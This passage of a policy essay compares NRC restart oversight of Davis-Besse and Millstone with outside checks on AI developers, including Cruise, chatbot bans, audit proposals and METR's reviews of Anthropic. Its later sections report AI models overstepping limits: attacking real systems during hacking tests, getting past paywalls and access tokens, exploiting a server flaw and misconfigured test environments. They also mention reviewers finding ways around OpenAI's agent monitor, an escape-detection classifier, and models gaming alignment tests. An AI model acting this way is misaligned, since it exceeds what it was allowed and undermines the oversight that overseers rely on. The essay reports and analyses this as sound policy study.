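In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million over the damaged reactor head, the largest fine the agency had issued at that point. In January 2006 the company accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges as long as a company meets agreed terms. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001, when the company was arguing that the reactor could safely keep running. Prosecutors also charged three people who had worked on the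 company's responses to the NRC, and juries convicted two of them.

This partly vindicated Buchanan and Lochbaum, who had asked the NRC to wait for the grand jury. They had been right to suspect dishonesty. They had also feared that someone responsible would still hold an important job at the restart, but the agreement did not show that anyone did.

The company's candour came into question again in 2007. While FirstEnergy was pursuing an insurance claim, its consultant, Exponent, reported that the cavity had grown much faster than the company had told the NRC. A fast-growing cavity would have been harder for the staff to notice, so the new account reduced the company's blame. The NRC learned of the report late and demanded an explanation. FirstEnergy said it stood by its original account and had been wrong not to tell the agency sooner. In August 2007 it accepted an order requiring better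 communication. The oversight panel had closed its checklist item on the accuracy of the company's information three years earlier, but inspecting old records could not have prevented this lapse.

In March 2010 FirstEnergy found new cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor head. This was the replacement head from Midland, and its tubes were made of the same alloy as those that had cracked before. The new cracks did not exist in 2004, but the reviewers could have asked then how long the alloy would last, since its weakness was the reason for the shutdown. This time the company was looking for cracks, and it repaired 24 tubes and replaced the head in 2011, years earlier than planned.

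Replacing the head exposed a fault that the restart checks had missed. When workers cut through the concrete shield building in October 2011, they found cracks inside the wall. FirstEnergy's investigators traced the cracks to moisture that froze in the concrete during the blizzard of 1978. If they were right, the cracks were already there in 2002, when the company cut an opening in the same building to bring in the Midland head. The NRC judged that the building could still perform its function.

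### What two recoveries can prove

Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, gave the most favourable verdict on the recoveries at Millstone and Davis-Besse. He called the NRC's interventions at these and several other plants "both successful and sustainable". He attributed the two plants' later problems to causes such as poor maintenance, deficient procedures and broken equipment rather than to a poor safety culture.

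His opinion carries some weight because he had opposed the Davis-Besse restart and often criticized the NRC. But he was also arguing that the NRC should apply to itself the remedy that had worked on others, which gave him a reason to present those cases as successes. His distinction is also hard to apply. In 2001 an observer could have called the boric acid at Davis-Besse a maintenance problem. And if the NRC was right that Dominion wilfully broke its rules, that violation was not a problem of maintenance, procedures or equipment.

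The best-known scholarly account is *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* (2001), by John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As a case study of Millstone alone, it can trace how managers and workers rebuilt trust, but it cannot show what would have happened without Little Harbor.

The records of two plants are too few to show how often recovered plants relapse. If a recovered plant relapses with probability *p*, the chance that neither plant relapses is (1 − *p*)², which falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches 0.78. Two clean records are therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a relapse rate as high as 78 per cent.

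Even a longer list of successes would need a comparison group, because so much else changed at the same time. Both companies replaced managers, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and had far more NRC inspectors on site than usual. The NRC also intervenes when a plant is at its worst, and some improvement is likely from that point whatever anyone does. The whole industry was improving too, with about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year on average since 2020 as between 2000 and 2004.

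Cooper, the Nebraska plant, restarted on its managers' promises and soon declined. It is the closest example of a restart without verification, and it supports the case for verification. The other plants in Lochbaum's report are evidence against it. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, for example, the NRC sent a warning letter in January 2009 and met the owner that July to review its plan, and Lochbaum counted that as a success too. Either the milder cases needed less intervention, or pressure from the regulator produces most of the improvement and outside verifiers add little. Nobody has compared matched plants to find out which.

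### From the watch list to safety culture labels

While the NRC was judging Millstone's management, it decided not to do the same at other plants. In mid-1998, around the time of the vote on Unit 3, the Commission told its staff to stop developing measures of licensees' management and to keep drawing conclusions from inspections and events.

The Reactor Oversight Process followed the same idea. In April 2000, it replaced both the watch list and an older system of grading plants. Critics had found the old grades inconsistent and subjective, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors now grade each significant finding by its effect on risk, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. These grades and performance figures, such as unplanned shutdowns, determine each plant's column in a table called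 the Action Matrix. Plants in Column 1 receive routine inspection. A Yellow finding puts a plant in Column 3, and a Red one or several Yellows puts it in Column 4. The new process made ratings easier to predict and explain, but Davis-Besse still scored green on everything while its reactor head corroded.

In August 2004, three months after the NRC told GAO that it would not routinely evaluate safety culture, the Commission gave its staff new instructions but again decided against regular inspections of culture. The staff instead built a system, fully in effect in 2006, in which inspectors label each finding with its main cause. The labels cover three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the safety-conscious work environment. If enough findings at one plant carry the same label within a year, the NRC declares a theme, and if the theme persists, it can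 open a formal issue with the company.

The worst performers, plants in Column 3 or 4, must carry out an independent safety culture assessment and have NRC inspectors check it before they can return to lighter oversight, according to a law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Plans Increased Focus on Reactor Safety Culture* (2023). This made a standing rule of what the NRC had improvised at Millstone and Davis-Besse, and it applies whether or not the reactor is shut down. The agency also wrote guidance for inspectors on judging culture through observation, interviews and focus groups. The Davis-Besse team had mostly had to borrow such guidance from abroad.

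In 2011 the Commission adopted a policy statement that defines safety culture as a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) quotes it in full. According to an NRC presentation published by the National Academies, the statement sets an expectation rather than a requirement, and the agency assesses culture mainly after an event or a decline in performance.

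Fort Calhoun in Nebraska was the next plant to go through Manual Chapter 0350. It shut down for refuelling in April 2011 and stayed down after the Missouri River flooded the site and an electrical fire in June led to a Red finding. The NRC set up an oversight panel that December. The panel's restart checklist covered the organization and its safety culture as well as flood protection. Unlike the two earlier companies, the owner, Omaha Public Power District, hired a more experienced operator, Exelon, to run the plant. The NRC approved the restart in December 2013. The owner closed Fort Calhoun permanently in October 2016 because it cost too much to run, so the recovery can be judged on less than three years of operation.

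The labels had some predictive value. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), plants given a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an event within the next year that raised the risk of core damage. The first result is weaker evidence, because inspectors assign both the labels and many of the grades that move a plant between columns.

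But the system rarely led to action. In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings with the same label to six. Over the following decade, plants reached the new thresholds 18 times, and the NRC opened only two formal issues. The old threshold would have produced 89 themes, though half of them would have lasted only one assessment period.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded in a March 2023 review that the labels had not fully met their aims. They proposed periodic safety culture inspections of 60 to 80 hours each, and wanted the option of evaluating culture at plants in Column 2, before their problems got worse. Two years later, Congress and the White House were asking the agency to inspect less.

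### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 ordered the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks.

The staff's first proposals, in June 2025, would have cut the number of culture labels from 23 to three, one for each area. Inspectors were spending a lot of time deciding which of several plausible labels fitted a minor finding, and the broad areas had triggered themes twice as often as the narrow labels. Some in the industry wanted to abolish the labels. The staff refused because problems in these areas had often been the root cause of serious trouble, and no other part of the process tracked safety culture.

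The staff also proposed to stop counting White findings together. Until then, three in one area had moved a plant to Column 3, where the independent culture assessment applies. No plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, so the immediate effect is small. But Davis-Besse had shown that a plant can decline through many problems that each look minor.

The commissioners split three to two on both changes, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) and its attached comments. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Wright (2025) voted against the new labels because he found the system still too subjective, and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) warned against this search, arguing that the agency had few specialists in behavioural science and that resident inspectors and industry bodies already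 gave it enough awareness of culture. Nieh also pointed out that the NRC had never designed the process to predict anything.

The remaining three commissioners disagreed about early warning. Crowell opposed both changes, writing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the labels give "insightful early indications of declining performance". In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano accepted the simpler labels but thought it premature to decide on White findings before anyone understood how all the changes would work together. Weaver, the fifth commissioner, approved everything. In January 2026 the secretary recorded the Commission's approval and an instruction to reconsider the threshold for a theme.

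In February 2026 the staff proposed a much larger cut, which would reduce routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, events and performance figures | 327 | 165 |

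The staff based their case on 25 years of data. The number of events that raised the risk of core damage had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and the average yearly number of findings worse than Green had been about 70 per cent lower since 2015, while inspection hours had fallen by only 7 per cent. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that inspectors had found few problems using the procedures the NRC dropped. At least two resident inspectors will stay at each site. Nieh, by then the chairman, said the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

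These are real improvements, and some inspections probably duplicated others. But the industry improved while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year, so the figures cannot show that it would have done as well with 1,245. The staff acknowledged that they could not determine exactly how many hours were needed. The NRC had reasoned the same way about Davis-Besse before 2002.

Several of the cuts affect inspections for the kinds of problems found at Millstone and Davis-Besse. Inspectors will spend less time checking for boric acid corrosion, which damaged Davis-Besse. The staff conceded that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, "some latent issues may be missed", and such issues kept Millstone shut. The NRC will rely mainly on resident inspectors to check whether workers feel free to speak up, though regional managers can still order a closer look.

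The staff also made it harder to record a finding. An issue must now have had some actual effect, such as a shutdown or a safety system out of service. One that might only harm future reliability counts as minor, though companies must still correct it. Under this test, an inspector who saw boric acid on a reactor head before anyone knew of damage beneath it might have no finding to record. Fewer findings also mean fewer labels, so themes will be harder to reach unless the staff lowers the threshold. The NRC's Midwestern region, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the paper. The agency has kept the objection private, but the paper says it concerned the new test for findings.

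The Commission approved the plan with changes in March 2026, according to the acting secretary's memo. The staff had wanted to end the team inspection that checks every two years whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it but reduced it to once every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. They cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. Those inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff wanted to replace them with a 175-hour inspection every year. The Commission chose to hold the new inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. It also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's resources move from oversight to licensing.

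In April the commissioners decided that the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks that test plant security. By 2028 the companies will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

Manual Chapter 0350 is still in effect, but *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposes abolishing the NRC's regional offices. That would eliminate the regional administrator who normally authorizes a restart under the chapter. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting its rules on licensing, safety oversight and siting for both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

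Some supporters of reform think the NRC is changing too much at once. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank that wants cheaper and faster licensing, called for "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change". In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh whose signatories counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety. The Commission has ordered such an assessment, to follow within two years of the final rules. The staff aims to finish its own review of the new inspection program in December 2028.

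## Outside checks on AI developers, 2023–2026

The NRC could keep a reactor shut because nobody may run one in the United States without its licence. No American or European law requires an AI developer to get a licence before it trains a model. The closest parallel to Millstone and Davis-Besse therefore comes from driverless-car companies, a part of the AI industry that did need permission to operate on public roads.

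### Cruise and its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. Many people at the company already knew about the dragging, but the staff at the meetings didn't mention it and relied on a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording.

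On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement. The state's public utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars, and two days later the company stopped its driverless operations in every city.

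Cruise and GM then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. To investigate the car, they hired the engineering consultancy Exponent, which had also worked for FirstEnergy on the Davis-Besse cavity. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 200,000 documents. In their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they blamed poor leadership, poor judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted playback in three meetings and nobody had described the dragging aloud. Exponent found that the car's software had misjudged where the pedestrian was and treated the crash as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over when it should have stayed still.

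Cruise acted on much of this before the report came out. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

The lawyers also concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion has looked weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had left out the dragging. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, having already paid federal road safety regulators $1.5 million and the state utilities commission $112,500. The lawyers had bluntly criticized the competence of Cruise's leaders but were gentler about their honesty, which mattered most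 to the DMV. Cruise and GM had chosen the firm and defined its task, whereas the NRC had approved both verifiers at Millstone.

Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers at the wheel, but GM stopped funding the taxi business that December, and Cruise never got its driverless permits in California back. The case shows that a regulator can halt an AI company partly because it no longer trusts what the company says, but not how the regulator would have decided that the company was fit to resume.

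### Blocked chatbots

Several governments have suspended AI services and later let them return.

| Service and country | Suspended | Restored | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Late March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | OpenAI explained its use of personal data, let people object to it and added an age check |
| DeepSeek, South Korea (new downloads only) | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | The company revised its privacy policy and carried out some of the regulator's recommendations |
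| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | X sent a letter listing steps to prevent misuse |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | X added safeguards, and the regulator said it would keep monitoring |

Italy and South Korea acted over personal data. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia called its decision to restore access conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

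The Italian case came closest to a restart procedure, because the data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of measures and a deadline. But in all four cases the regulators were concerned with what a service did in their country. They did not ask why the company had released it in that condition, or whether its managers would do the same again. The two Grok suspensions lasted about two and three weeks and ended because of new safeguards and commitments from the company, much as the Cooper shutdown had. A blocked image tool is easier to test than a reactor's management, though, because an official can type in the forbidden request.

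### A plan for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for examining a developer as an organization. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

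The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour by the AI system, including pursuit of the wrong goal;
- theft of models or users' data;
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

An auditor who tests a model in isolation can miss harm that comes from models the company uses only internally, or from the way managers decide what is safe enough to release. Under the plan, auditors would therefore examine governance and computing hardware as well as software. They would periodically assess slower-changing matters in depth, including safety culture, and use automated monitoring for faster-changing ones. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, which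 could happen within days.

Four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which leans heavily on information from the company | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
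| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The limitation in the last row is serious for a company halted because its regulator no longer trusted it. By this account, no auditor today could rule out that such a company was still deceiving people.

The requested access covers the internal workings of models, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or AI tools might summarize material that no outsider may see. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

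The proposed rules on independence cover several of the problems that came up at Millstone. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient firm, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting. Auditors could choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation.

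The plan's 48 contributors acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of competent auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Several of the contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for such work. The plan describes audits of companies that are already operating, and its summary has no equivalent of a restart decision, in which somebody must say yes or no.

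A deeper objection is that auditors have little to check against. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies do not make structured, standard safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. She added that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests are ambiguous too, because the model may have learned to game them in training. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that does more of this checking than almost anyone.

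### METR inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California. It says it has tried out risk assessments with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, though they let it use their models for free.

METR's reviews of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started modestly. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and other material. METR considered the exercise a real improvement on earlier scrutiny but acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

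The next reviews were more critical. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. The company had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including results from its own tests.

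Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact METR's review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators, but Accenture fits these criteria poorly because it had set up a business group with Anthropic in December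 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. The NRC accepted a similar compromise with Sargent & Lundy, but in that case a regulator had weighed the conflict of interest.

In its main assessment under the new approach, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. If models help to build their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last and leave less time for safety work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews. According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company gave them training measures, computing budgets,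 test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance, and that the company could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

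METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. If so, the company would have improved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, rather than twice. The gains may also be smaller in messier work, since well-specified tasks are the ones a computer can grade.

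### A number just under two

The exact size of the acceleration mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was slightly under two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but said the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It concluded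 that the public report "overall understates" what was happening (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but readers were unlikely to guess from it that the company was very close to its own warning line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. It had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, so METR may have hastened the statement but did not clearly cause it.

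This is the clearest case so far of an outside verifier catching a gap between what a developer knew and what it told the public. METR could catch the gap only because it had both versions of the report.

### What the company took out

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the missing items, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement and details of possible bottlenecks.

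Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave the same reason, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. If acceleration is the danger, publishing instructions for it would make matters worse, but a public agency with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it to competitors. The NRC received every Millstone finding when the company running the plant did. Mowshowitz, who thought the redactions were an acceptable trade for getting the report, still wanted Congress to see the full version and supported a call to subpoena it.

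Anthropic had earlier imposed another restriction, dropping METR's planned check of how the company split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did this midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should see, and it is an AI developer's closest equivalent to a nuclear plant's choice between production and maintenance. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's findings would have been reassuring.

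METR disclosed weaknesses of its own. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. It needed Anthropic's permission to come back, although it did not depend on the company for fees the way the Millstone verifiers had depended on Northeast Utilities.

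METR has done shorter, more practical checks elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found some. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic halts its own work

During 2026 Anthropic also suspended some of its own activities. In the summer it disclosed that models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Another attacked a company's website in four runs. The same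 outside partner built the tests involved in all four incidents, so outside evaluators can introduce risks as well as guard against them.

Anthropic's first search of its logs missed the fourth incident. The prospect of outside review improved the search. The incident came to light while staff were preparing records for METR, and the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" as well as faults in the models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its internal ones, paused some training and moved staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before its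 members returned to their old jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic's monitors also found misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a breach outside.

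These exit criteria are the closest an AI developer has come to a restart checklist. The company wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them.

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In one case, during an internal statistics project, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without anyone asking it to. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company called the impact minimal, said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, and judged these actions much less severe than the summer's incidents.

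Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension restricts the company's testing, since tests without the internet provide less evidence of how a model behaves with it. But Anthropic imposed the suspension voluntarily, so it can end it at any time without a regulator agreeing that the causes are gone.

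### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

The law now requires leading developers to disclose much more than it did in 2023, but it rarely requires an outsider to check those disclosures.

| | Outside checks | Incident reports | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Outside model evaluations under a voluntary code, with exceptions | To the EU's AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU-wide protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act |
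| California | None required; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Protection for staff who work on serious safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel |
| New York (from January 2027) | None required | To the state within 72 hours | General state labour law only |
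| US federal law | None required | No general duty | No law specific to AI |

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice spells out how a company can comply, and most leading developers have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The code calls for independent outside evaluators but excuses a company that searches in good time and finds no qualified one.

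Signatories of the code also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign of it, which Little Harbor would have recognized, is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such answers proved to be weak evidence at Millstone and Davis-Besse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also give anyone who raises a concern through their anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation. But the Act's specific protection for people who raise concerns covers only employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may fall outside it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have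 required annual independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model and assigns oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The White House accord is a pledge without the force of law. Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let workers who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department, much as nuclear workers can. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying advanced systems.

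### Who could order a halt

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, as the NRC did with its confirmatory orders.

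Organizational failure could therefore lead to a halt in Europe, but only indirectly. The Commission would have to show that poor management had caused a breach of the Act or a serious risk from a model. The remedy would remove the model from the European market, but it would not stop the developer from training the next one elsewhere or using it internally. METR found most of the acceleration it was worried about in internal use. The Act also has no procedure for deciding that a company's management has recovered.

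California and New York rely on fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as the NRC's fines were for reactor owners. Neither state's law sets up anything like an NRC restart panel.

Federal agencies can sometimes reach the same result through general law. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It said the company had not tested the system's accuracy, trained its staff properly or taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers wrongly flagged as shoplifters. These are management failures, but Rite Aid used the technology and did not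 develop it. The ban also ran for a fixed period, so the company could not shorten it by proving it had reformed.

A blog post by the software company Apolo mentions in passing that the US government ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable offline soon after its release, which may be a more direct precedent. The post doesn't give the agency, legal basis or reason, so it can't support any conclusion about federal powers.

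## Could outside verifiers show that a halted AI developer is fit to resume?

No regulator has yet made an AI developer prove that its management had reformed before letting it resume work. So the nuclear method can be tried only on paper, by drafting the order such a company might receive and asking which parts would fail.

### What others have taken from nuclear regulation

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Of these works, only a small, recent group examines domestic safety regulation. In that group, Judge and colleagues call for a single outside oversight body with deep technical expertise, complemented by private auditors. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits.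 Stein and colleagues come closest to the Millstone arrangement. They suggest that private firms could audit a developer's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body takes part directly in the most safety-critical model tests.

The critics Hatz lists, including Kaushik, Stewart, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero, object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, is developed mainly by private companies, and is advancing quickly on an uncertain course. These are good arguments against copying a weapons treaty. They matter less for an order about one company's managers, because an investigator can read the file on a retaliation complaint whether the company makes electricity or software. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies would not work.

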